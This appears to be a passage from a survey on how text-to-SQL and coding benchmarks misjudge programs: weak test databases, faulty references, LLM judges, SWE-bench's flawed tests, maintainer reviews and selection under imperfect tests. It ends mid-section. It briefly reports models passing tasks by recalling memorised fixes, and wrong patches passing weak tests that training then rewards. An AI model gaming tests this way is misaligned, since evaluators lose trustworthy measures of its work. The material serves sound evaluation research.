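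Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) argue in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* that ignoring duplicates means assuming that a query with `DISTINCT` and one without are equally good answers to every question. That assumption is reasonable for "What ages do people have?" but not for a list of payments, where two payments of the same amount should both appear. They point out that other lenient rules, such as ignoring column order or value types, also prevent some false rejects but cause some false accepts.

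Evaluators can check how much their scores depend on the comparison rule by applying more than one. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) built *ParSEval*, a tool that lets developers compare systems under the set and multiset rules and look at individual failures.

### Distilled test suites

The obvious remedy for a weak test database is to use more databases. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, worked out how to choose them. (This is a different Zhong from the one who led the work on WikiSQL.) For each reference query, their method does the following:

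1. It makes near variants of the query, each with one change. For the query about people called Alice, it might change 34 to 33, replace `>=` with `>`, or drop a condition. These are mutants of the reference, and there are 94 per query on average.
2. It generates 1,000 random databases with the same tables and columns as the original. Some values come from the reference query or are close to values in it, so a table of people might include the ages 34 and 35 and the name "aAlicegg".
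3. It goes through the databases one at a time and keeps a database only if it separates the reference from a variant that none of the databases kept so far has separated.

They applied this method to Spider, the benchmark of database queries on which Shi and colleagues later tested MBR-Exec. The method kept an average of 42 databases per query, which distinguished more than 99% of the variants from their reference queries, while Spider's own databases missed 5%. Running all the reference queries on the new databases took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original ones.

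The new tests lowered the scores of 21 systems by 6.5 percentage points on average and by 9.0 at most. On the hardest questions, scores fell by 11.0 points on average. The paper calls these figures false positive rates, but they are percentages of all queries, not just the incorrect ones.

To check the new tests, they examined 100 predicted queries that passed them but failed a text comparison with their reference queries. All 100 were equivalent to their references. This is good evidence that the tests accept few wrong queries of that kind, but the sample excluded queries that passed both checks.

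Random data rarely produce exact matches between values. One variant returned dogs no older than the average instead of dogs younger than the average. The two queries return different results only if some dog is exactly the average age, and none of the random databases contained such a dog.

Random data can also be unrealistic. A table of basketball results might record both teams' scores and whether team A won. In real data these agree, so a query can use either to find the winner. A random database may contain a game that team A won with the lower score, and a correct query would then fail.

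### SpotIt

Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, replaced random generation with a search. Their system, SpotIt, uses bounded equivalence checking, in which a solver looks for a small database on which the predicted and reference queries differ. Their simplest example is a pair of queries on a table `R`:

```sql
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1;
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2;
```

Suppose the table has one row, with an unknown id $x$. The query with `id > 1` returns the row if $x > 1$, and the query with `id > 2` returns it if $x > 2$. The results differ when exactly one query returns the row, so the solver needs an $x$ that satisfies

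$$(x > 1 \wedge x \le 2)\ \vee\ (x \le 1 \wedge x > 2)$$

The value $x = 2$ satisfies the left-hand bracket, though no number satisfies the right-hand one, so the queries return different results on a one-row table whose id is 2. If the conditions had been `id > 1` and `id >= 2`, no whole number would have distinguished them, and the solver would have moved on to tables with two rows.

Real queries combine several tables and use dates and text, so their formulas are much longer. Klopfenstein and colleagues extended an existing tool, VeriEQL, to cover more of these operations. The share of query pairs it could handle rose from 84–87% to 94–97%, depending on the text-to-SQL system. They applied SpotIt only to predicted queries that had passed BIRD's own test:

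1. The solver searches databases with at most one row per table, then at most two, and so on up to five.
2. When it finds a database on which the queries should differ, SpotIt runs both queries on it in SQLite, a real database program.
3. If the actual results differ under BIRD's set rule, SpotIt marks the predicted query wrong.
4. If the solver finds no difference, cannot handle the query or runs out of time, the query keeps its pass.

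SpotIt needs to run the queries because the solver's model of SQL is not exact. The queries returned different results in SQLite on between 93% and 96% of the databases SpotIt found. In one of the exceptions, two rows were tied in a sort, and the solver and SQLite ordered them differently. Finding a database took less than four seconds on average for every system.

Klopfenstein and colleagues tested ten systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. Their scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points. These are the six that ranked highest on BIRD's own test:

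| System | BIRD's test | Rank | SpotIt | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.32% | 1 | 58.80% | 3 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 2 | 59.84% | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 3 | 55.87% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% | 4 | 59.45% | 2 |
| CSC-SQL, 7B | 69.17% | 5 | 58.54% | 4 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% | 6 | 56.58% | 5 |

The other four systems kept their ranks. The new order at the top is weak evidence of which systems are best, since the top four scores under SpotIt are within 1.3 points of each other. Running each system's queries on the databases found for the other systems lowered the scores by up to one more point.

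On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider, GPT-5's score fell from 42.2% to 36.3%, and that of a system called OmniSQL fell from 34.1% to 22.2%. The solver could handle only 51% of GPT-5's query pairs and 61% of OmniSQL's, so it may have missed many differences.

A difference that appears only in an unrealistic database may not matter. The solver can invent account types such as "2147483648", or break rules that real data always follow. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, extracts likely rules from BIRD's databases, such as a column's range or permitted values. A language model then discards or loosens rules that seem to be accidents of the data, and the solver must obey the rules that remain.

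Scores fell by 6.1 to 8.8 points with these rules, which required the data to be plausible, and by 8.7 to 12.5 points when the same software ran without them. The rules therefore eliminated 25% to 32% of the differences, depending on the system.

Loosening the rules can be important. One BIRD question asks about districts where the average income is more than $8,000 but no more than $9,000. The predicted query correctly uses `> 8000`, but the reference uses `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which includes 8,000. The lowest income in the test database is 8,110, so the two queries return the same result. If the solver had treated 8,110 as a real minimum, it would never have tried 8,000.

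### When the reference is wrong

In the income example, BIRD's own test accepts a correct query, though only because the database does not contain the value that would separate it from the faulty reference. SpotIt finds that value and marks the correct query wrong. A stricter comparison can therefore make a verdict worse:

| Predicted query | Reference query | BIRD's test, if the results happen to match | SpotIt, if it finds any difference |
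|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | false accept | correctly rejects |
| correct | wrong | correctly accepts | false reject |
| wrong | wrong in the same way | false accept | false accept, as there is no difference to find |

To see which of these cases were common, Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen differences between the reference queries and those of the 32B version of CSC-SQL. The predicted query was wrong in 26% of them, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. Faulty reference queries caused more than half of the differences.

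That system's score had fallen by 12.5 points. If wrong predictions caused 26% of the fall, BIRD's test had overrated the system by about 3.3 points, or anywhere from 2 to 5 given the small sample. Most of the fall reflects problems with the benchmark.

On 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that passed BIRD's test but that SpotIt could distinguish from the reference query. Klopfenstein and colleagues found a faulty reference in 31 of these questions, an ambiguous question in three, and real prediction errors in two. A reference is more likely to be faulty when all ten systems disagree with it, so 31 out of 36 is not an estimate for BIRD as a whole.

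One faulty reference is supposed to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain antibody. It contains this condition, slightly simplified:

```sql
WHERE rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The writer presumably meant to exclude both codes, `-` and `+-`. But SQLite treats `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only `-`. The mistake resembles the misplaced `or` in HumanEval's date function. None of the ten systems wrote a query equivalent to this reference.

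Faulty references also cause failures on BIRD's own test. CSC-SQL 32B and at least eight of the other nine systems failed that test on 294 questions. Klopfenstein and colleagues suggest that if most of the references for these questions are wrong too, even a perfect system could not score much above 80%. But they did not inspect the questions, and some may simply be hard.

Jin and colleagues later checked two benchmarks for errors. They had a language-model agent examine each question, its reference query and the data. People then checked everything the agent flagged and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of the 121 questions with public references (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0. Spider 2.0's maintainers updated their references in October 2025, after Jin and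 colleagues had taken their copy, so the 62.8% figure describes the older version.

The totals include ambiguous questions and wrong background information as well as faulty queries. One note in BIRD defines "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, which leaves out kindergarten. Some Formula 1 queries do not count drivers as finishers if they were one or more laps behind the winner. A Spider 2.0 query swaps latitude and longitude.

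More recently, *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) audited the 106 questions in BIRD's financial database. Four language models flagged 65 of them, and the researchers judged 27 reference queries (25.5% of the 106) to be faulty and 16 questions to be ambiguous. A separate annotator agreed about 23 of the 27. In one example, the question asks about 2 September 1998, but the reference query looks up 20 August 1997. The researchers did not check questions that no model had flagged, so there may be more errors.

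These audits use different definitions and cover different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Both found too many errors to ignore when comparing systems whose scores differ by only a few points.

Jin and colleagues also measured how much the errors affect scores. They took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on both versions. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. A system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The average change in rank was five places, and the largest was nine.

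With only 100 questions, a score of 62% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the new ranks are uncertain as well. The corrections also changed the wording of 19 questions, and clearer questions may be easier to answer. But CHESS went from wrong to right on 12 questions where only the reference had changed. In 11 of those cases, its original query already matched the corrected reference, so these were false rejects.

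### Correct queries that fail

A correct query can fail even when the reference is right, because most questions leave some choices open. Renggli and colleagues give several examples:

| Question | Reasonable answers |
|---|---|
| List the names of all the people | first names only; first and last names in two columns; full names in one column |
| What is the first name of the oldest person? | one name; all the names, if several people are tied; the name and the age |
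| Get me the first names of inactive people | people whose status is "false"; everyone whose status is not "true", including suspended people |

An extra column makes every row different, so a query that returns the oldest person's name and age fails if the reference returns only the name. Formatting can also make a query fail. Jin and colleagues report seven Spider 2.0 questions where a query passes only if it removes quotation marks from the output, a requirement not included in the questions.

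The simplest solution is to put the missing details in the question, such as which columns to return and what to do about ties. Evaluators can also store several reference queries and accept a match with any of them. A more lenient comparison takes less work but may accept wrong queries. If the harness ignored extra columns, for example, a query that returned every column in the table would pass whenever it found the right rows.

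### Language models as judges

Another option is to give a language model the question and both queries, often with their results, and ask whether the predicted query is acceptable. The model can treat a column of weekday names as equivalent to a column of numbers from 0 to 6. It may also detect a missing condition that does not affect the results on the test database.

The case for judges is strongest in business software. Zeng and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that users there often need only *weak equivalence*, where two queries would very probably give the same results on the data people actually use, or would after a trivial edit. Rejecting a useful query can do more harm than accepting one with a minor flaw. They note that execution accuracy has an advantage for academic benchmarks because it is objective and reproducible.

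A lenient judge can raise a score considerably. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) tests queries about crime in Chicago. After some tidying of names, numbers and row order, 73.5% of 3,840 responses matched the reference. A judge accepted another 459, which raised the reported "execution accuracy" to 85.5%. Nobody checked those 459 by hand, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain is real. The paper reports both figures, so readers can use the lower one.

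Liu, Wu and Fang checked GPT-4o mini as a judge of queries in a system already in use. They measured its agreement with human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.42 on 200 random queries. On 234 queries drawn mainly from those the judge had flagged, kappa was 0.04, and the judge rejected 77% of the queries that people considered correct.

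Most of the mistaken rejections occurred because the judge took some of the data's letter codes for income groups, such as E and z, to be invalid. It rejected queries for returning rows with these codes, although the questions had not asked to exclude them. Hiding the results from the judge raised kappa to 0.37, but the judge then accepted 60% of the wrong queries.

Two stronger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7, did much better, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.93 on the random queries and 0.72 and 0.71 on the contested ones. Adding the weak judge to a somewhat stronger one made the verdicts worse, because the weak judge was nearly always wrong when the two disagreed. Three good judges all agreed on 90% of the contested queries, with a kappa of 0.79 on those. The researchers recommend sending the other 10% to people.

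A judge may also give different verdicts on the same query from one call to the next, so Zeng and colleagues run it several times. Still, a judge may be the only option once a system is in use, since users' questions do not come with reference queries. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) has a model compare the query with the question alone. The model assumes that all the tables and columns in the query exist, so it can approve a query that would not run.

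### Queries without a fixed result

Execution accuracy depends on a query having one result on a given database. A streaming SQL query has no single result, because it runs continuously over incoming data and can withdraw rows it has already returned. To compare two such queries fairly, the harness would have to replay the same events to both and stop them at the same point. *FlinkEval* (2026), a benchmark for streaming queries, therefore does not report execution accuracy. Instead, two language models judge each query, and a third settles disagreements.

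Queries with AI operators cause a similar problem. Some database systems now let a query ask a language model about each row, for instance whether a photograph shows a red car or whether a review is positive. In *The Stochastic Shift*, Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues (2026) at Google describe a question asking for the number of positive reviews of a film. The reference query tells the model to determine whether the review is positive, and the predicted query asks, "Is this review positive?" The reference query counts 9 reviews, and the predicted query counts 11, including those 9. Both queries are reasonable and differ only on borderline reviews, but the predicted query fails because the counts don't match.

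Alrashed and colleagues had a language model write queries for SemBench, a benchmark with text, images and audio, on two platforms. They checked by hand which queries were correct and then compared several ways of scoring them:

| Method | Correct queries accepted, BigQuery | Wrong queries rejected, BigQuery | Correct queries accepted, ThalamusDB | Wrong queries rejected, ThalamusDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
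| Execution accuracy | 36.0% | 90.9% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Judge that imagines a small test database | 68.0% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Judge that explains and compares the queries | 76.0% | 90.9% | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| Judge that sees the AI part separately | 100% | 90.9% | 91.7% | 100% |

Execution accuracy rejected most of the correct queries. It also accepted a wrong query that left out `DISTINCT`, because the test database contained no duplicates. The judge that generated its own small database caught this mistake because its data included duplicates, but it rejected about a third of the correct queries.

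Alrashed and colleagues propose the method in the last row, which splits each query into two parts. In one part, the harness replaces the AI condition with `TRUE`, leaving an ordinary query with a fixed result. The other part contains the AI condition. The harness runs both parts and the full query, and a language model rates the ordinary logic and the AI instructions separately.

The percentages come from very small samples, with 25 correct and 11 wrong queries on BigQuery and 12 correct and 3 wrong ones on ThalamusDB. A single wrong query on ThalamusDB changes the rejection rate by 33 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote and judged the queries. The evidence that execution accuracy rejects many correct queries of this kind is still fairly strong, because the cause is clear and the rates are low on both platforms. The near-perfect scores for the split method need a larger test with a different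 judge.

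## Judging changes to existing software by its tests

Much of programming is changing existing software, and many newer benchmarks have agents do this by fixing a bug or adding a feature in a real project. The harness then runs the project's own tests instead of comparing outputs with a reference program's. Developers wrote these tests for one particular change, so the tests may accept a different change that is wrong or reject one that is right.

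### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an *issue*, which is a bug report or request, and the *pull request* that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed code change that the project's *maintainers* review before deciding whether to merge it. Many studies use one of two subsets, SWE-bench Lite with 300 tasks or SWE-bench Verified with 500.

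The tests for each task fall into two groups. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix, so they check whether a change solves the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The harness scores an agent like this:

1. It gives the agent the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, but not the tests.
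2. It saves the agent's edits as a *patch*, a list of lines added and removed.
3. It applies the patch to a clean copy of the old code and adds the test files from the original pull request.
4. It runs those files and reads the log to see which tests passed.
5. It counts the task as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

The original fix determined which tests went into which group, but unlike a reference program, it is never run on new inputs. The only inputs are those the project's developers put in their tests.

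Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, describe a task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the issue asks for it to handle missing values. Here are the original fix and an agent's patch, both simplified:

```python
# original fix: drop every pair with a missing value
data = data.dropna(subset=["x", "y"])

# agent's patch: drop missing values from each column separately
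x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("different numbers of values")
```

The project's test has missing values in both columns at once, so the agent's patch removes the same number of values from each column and the test passes. If only an x value is missing, the columns end up with different lengths and the patch stops with an error, even though the task was to handle missing values.

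Worse, the agent's patch can fit a curve to points that are not in the data. Suppose the pairs are (1, 2), (missing, 4), (3, 6) and (4, missing). The original fix keeps (1, 2) and (3, 6). The agent's patch keeps the x values 1, 3, 4 and the y values 2, 4, 6. The two lists have the same length, so it fits a curve to (1, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 6), although only (1, 2) is in the data.

### Wrong fixes that pass

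Yu and colleagues found the seaborn fault by having a language model, GPT-4o, choose the files, functions and lines where new tests belonged and then write the tests. They ran these on the original fix and on agents' patches that had already passed the old tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the old tests were inadequate.

They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, 23 in Lite and 26 in Verified (some are in both). On those tasks, the new tests showed that 170 of the 599 passing patches in Lite were wrong, as were 92 of the 584 in Verified.

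The harness had also been parsing its logs incorrectly. One test in the web framework Django produces a log entry that spans two lines, and the harness recorded a comment on the second line as the test's name. More than half of the tasks had such errors in their test lists. With the log reader corrected as well, the number of wrong patches known to have passed rose to 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified, or 345 in all. Of the 169 in Verified, 77 were found only because of the corrected log reader.

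The harness also leaves out many of the project's tests, because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, reran passing patches from three agents on every test file in the project. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

They then built a tool, PatchDiff, that uses a language model to generate tests that one patch passes and the other fails. It showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the original fix. A difference does not prove that a patch is wrong, since the issue may allow either behaviour. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect, though with a sample this small the true share could be about 20% to 40%. Combining both kinds of error, they estimated that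 about 11% of passing patches were wrong and that scores were about 6 points too high.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy could not create ordinary points because a check wrongly identified their coordinates as imaginary. The original fix corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. SWE-bench's tests did not include such a point.

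### Correct fixes that fail

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove SWE-bench tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and in August 2024 released the 500 they approved. The subset became a standard measure for new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

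| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the original fix that other correct fixes need not share | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

Tests can be too strict, as in a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram generator use the types that programmers write in their code. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before the tests check its diagrams.

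A SymPy task has the second flaw. The original pull request fixed three issues with one function, but the task description covers only one. Agents often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model struggled with, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500. If nobody could solve the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

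Some models solved tasks that should have been almost impossible, including 31 that OpenAI counted for its own GPT-5.2. In one from Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. The projects are public, so models can learn about the original fixes in training. When OpenAI probed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes word for word. Requiring an unstated name therefore favours a model that remembers the original fix over one that has only worked out a correct fix.

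OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older one "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has larger tasks, but its tests also come from the history of existing projects. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* describes an audit of the benchmark that the company Datacurve published in May 2026. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, for 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Its verdict differed from the test result on about a third of the attempts. The tests accepted a patch that the model judged wrong in 8.5% of cases and rejected a patch that the model judged correct in 24%.

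Datacurve had an interest in the result, since it published these figures alongside its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. Some of the disagreements may also be mistakes by the judge. DeepSWE's approach does address the problem, though. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks from scratch, and its tests check what the software does without requiring a specific implementation.

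OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, makes the criticism of SWE-Bench Pro more credible. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Agents that could run the code investigated these tasks, and a researcher reviewed their findings. Through this process, 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were judged broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were judged broken in their reviews. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

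OpenAI's 30% is a share of tasks, while Datacurve's third is a share of attempts, so neither figure directly confirms the other. The best models had already scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. They may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original fix, or submitted an incomplete fix that passed weak tests. The human reviewers named weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share in the agents' review.

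### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Benchmarks can also develop faults after their release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, where tests check the state of a machine after an agent has worked on it. The benchmark's makers had reviewed the tasks and looked for ways to cheat before releasing it. Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, some of which had more than one kind:

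- In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task asked for a faster database query, and its tests failed any agent that changed a single byte of the database file, which the instructions had not forbidden.
- In 43%, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website.
- In 29%, the task did not allow enough memory, storage or time.

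Language-model agents searched for the defects. One agent collected the task files, records of earlier attempts and user complaints. A second classified the problem and proposed a repair, and a third reran the known correct solution and challenged the diagnosis. Maintainers made the final decision. Their review was necessary because 43% of the tasks the agents flagged were not among those finally repaired, and the agents missed 29% of the repaired tasks.

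A repair can change either the tests or the task description. For the database task, the maintainers kept the strict test and added the rule to the instructions. This makes the verdict fair, but the task now differs slightly from the original.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. An earlier abstract of the work reports that scores rose by up to 12 points. The agents' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. That corresponds to a typical move of about one and a half places. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code moved the most, by three places. Some of this movement could be ordinary variation between runs.

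Other repairs have changed rankings more:

| Benchmark | Repair | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | more tests and a corrected log reader | 18 of 44 entries changed rank |
| SWE-bench Verified | more tests and a corrected log reader | 11 of 45 entries changed rank |
| BIRD, 100 database questions | 48 corrected questions | 16 systems moved five places on average, and nine at most |
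| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 of 89 tasks repaired | 19 agents moved three places at most |

Counting changed ranks can make a small effect look large. At the top of SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the correction only turned first and second place into a tie. The BIRD changes were much bigger, but they are based on only 100 questions.

Repairing a benchmark is less likely to change the rankings if the systems' scores are far apart or if the defects affect them all about equally. Of the 28 repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, 19 were hard. The repairs raised the scores of most of the stronger agents, while the two weakest, which rarely solve hard tasks, scored slightly lower. A faulty benchmark can therefore still distinguish strong agents from weak ones. It is much less reliable for choosing between two close competitors, and its scores are a poor estimate of how many tasks an agent can solve.

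### What maintainers look for

Correct tests still miss much of what matters in a shared code base. Two patches that behave identically get the same result, even if one is clear and the other is too tangled to maintain. Tests also don't show whether a patch follows the project's conventions or duplicates an existing function. They can detect a security vulnerability, but it may appear only on a hostile input that none of them include.

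METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge such patches for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches, written by five models for 95 tasks. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

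The maintainers accepted 68% of the original fixes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after this adjustment, and about 35 points lower without it. METR concluded that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

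Some rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so they were ordinary false accepts. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards. Maintainers accepted only a slightly larger share of patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests, but the maintainers rejected them for poor quality.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which seems doubtful after OpenAI's audit. In a small sample of failing patches, it found a valid one for 1 of 27 issues, and correcting for that rate made little difference. Unlike in normal practice, the maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks and the agents could not respond to criticism, but the patches also did not have to include new tests. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work. The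 newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

This study is stronger evidence than METR's earlier comparison, which covered 18 tasks and one model and used METR's own staff as reviewers. The earlier tasks were also much larger. Their original fixes changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in this study.

### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is a benchmark that tries to build the maintainers' judgement into the score. Its maker, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain how maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the criteria for grading them:

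| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Run tests, after a language model has adapted them to the patch's function names if necessary |
| Does it break anything or violate formatting rules? | Run the project's build and style checks |
| Are the agent's own tests useful? | Run them on the old code, where they should fail |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limit which files and how many lines it may change |
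| Is the code well designed? | Have a language model apply the maintainer's written criteria |

Adapting the tests would deal with the Pylint problem, because the harness could replace `get_annotation` with the name the agent chose. But a language model could then alter the tests before they run, and a bad alteration could let a wrong patch pass.

Some criteria are *blockers*, which a patch must meet to score anything. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that every warning in a program should use. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the output could detect the difference. The patch still fails a blocker, because if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new place.

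Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blockers. It also puts more weight on requirements that an agent should work out for itself, such as fixing the same bug in a neighbouring piece of code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at release, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The scores of the eight models Cognition compared spanned about 11 points on the previous version and 28 points on this one.

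The 45.5% score measures points earned, not the proportion of patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that meets all the blockers earns a weighted share of the remaining points, so the proportion of patches that meet all the blockers is probably higher than 45.5%. No maintainer reviews the individual patches, so the results depend on how well the written criteria match what a maintainer would decide.

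In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers had found an overlooked case. One audit found a security vulnerability in a merged change. A merged change can therefore be a poor standard for judging other fixes, even if it passed human review.

### Why evaluators still run the tests

Tests are easy to rerun, so Yu and colleagues could recheck patches that agents had submitted months earlier, without running the agents again or asking anyone for a new opinion. Writing the extra tests cost $1.60 per task in model fees, and running everything took 300 hours of machine time. A FrontierCode task took its maintainer more than 40 hours to build, though that includes much more than grading.

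Test results are also easier to reproduce than reviewers' verdicts. In a stable environment, the same patch gets the same result whoever submits it, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. It is also much easier to show that a test is wrong than that a reviewer's standards were slightly too high. Anyone can point to the faulty line, as with `get_annotation`, correct it and rescore every agent.

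Scoring patches against written criteria still involves taste. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu criticises Senior SWE-Bench, which awards a "tasteful solve" only if a patch scores above a cut-off on a list of criteria and is less than twice as long as the reference. Both limits are matters of judgement, and changing either could change which model ranks first. Test writers also make choices, but their tests apply those choices to every patch in the same way.

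Tests can check every patch for the behaviour the task requires, and maintainers can review a random sample of the patches that pass, without knowing who wrote them. Maintainers should also review some of the patches that fail, since otherwise nobody will notice when a test rejects good work.

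## When programs are optimised to pass the tests

A test suite can have low error rates on an ordinary sample of programs and still become unreliable when developers use it to choose programs or train a model. Choosing programs by their test results keeps every wrong program that passes. Training rewards those programs, so the model may learn to write more of them.

### Choosing programs by their tests

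Suppose a developer samples 10,000 programs for a hard task and only 2% are correct. If the test suite accepts all the correct programs and 1% of the wrong ones, it accepts 200 correct programs and 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones. Only 67% of the accepted programs are then correct.

If $s$ is the share of samples that are correct, and $a$ and $b$ are again the false-accept and false-reject rates, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

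$$\frac{s(1-b)}{s(1-b)+(1-s)a}$$

With the same suite, this share falls quickly as tasks get harder:

| Correct samples | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 80 | 96% |
| 2% | 200 | 98 | 67% |
| 0.5% | 50 | about 100 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| none | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The real fall may be steeper, because the table assumes the tests are equally good for every task. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with unreliable rewards, predicts that test quality will get worse as problems get harder.

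Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. Many developers sample programs until one passes. If 0.1% of samples are correct and the suite accepts 1% of wrong programs, they have a 96% chance of finding a passing program within 300 attempts, but that program has only a 9% chance of being correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that false accepts limit the accuracy this method can reach, however many programs the model writes. Better tests help. If the suite accepted only 0.1% of wrong programs, 95% of the accepted programs in the 2% row would be correct.

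A program chosen for passing certain tests will score 100% on them whether or not it is correct. Scoring it fairly requires *held-out tests*, which nobody has used to choose programs or train the model. If a developer picks a leap-year function using 2023, 2024 and 2000, a held-out test with 1900 can still catch a function that only checks divisibility by 4. Zheng and colleagues use this approach on contest problems. They filter candidate programs with the public example tests, then measure how often at least one of the few they submit passes the full suite.

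The same caution applies to choosing models. Zheng and colleagues searched for the best combination of five versions of a model on one edition of LiveCodeBench. The combination they found raised pass@250 by 3.3% over the best single version, but they treated this as a best case because they had chosen and scored the combination on the same problems. On a newer edition, the combination helped only with enough candidates and submissions.

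### Training on looser tests

In reinforcement learning for code, the model writes a group of programs for a task, the harness runs them, and each program gets a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for passing and 0 for failing. A common method called GRPO then calculates an *advantage* for each program:
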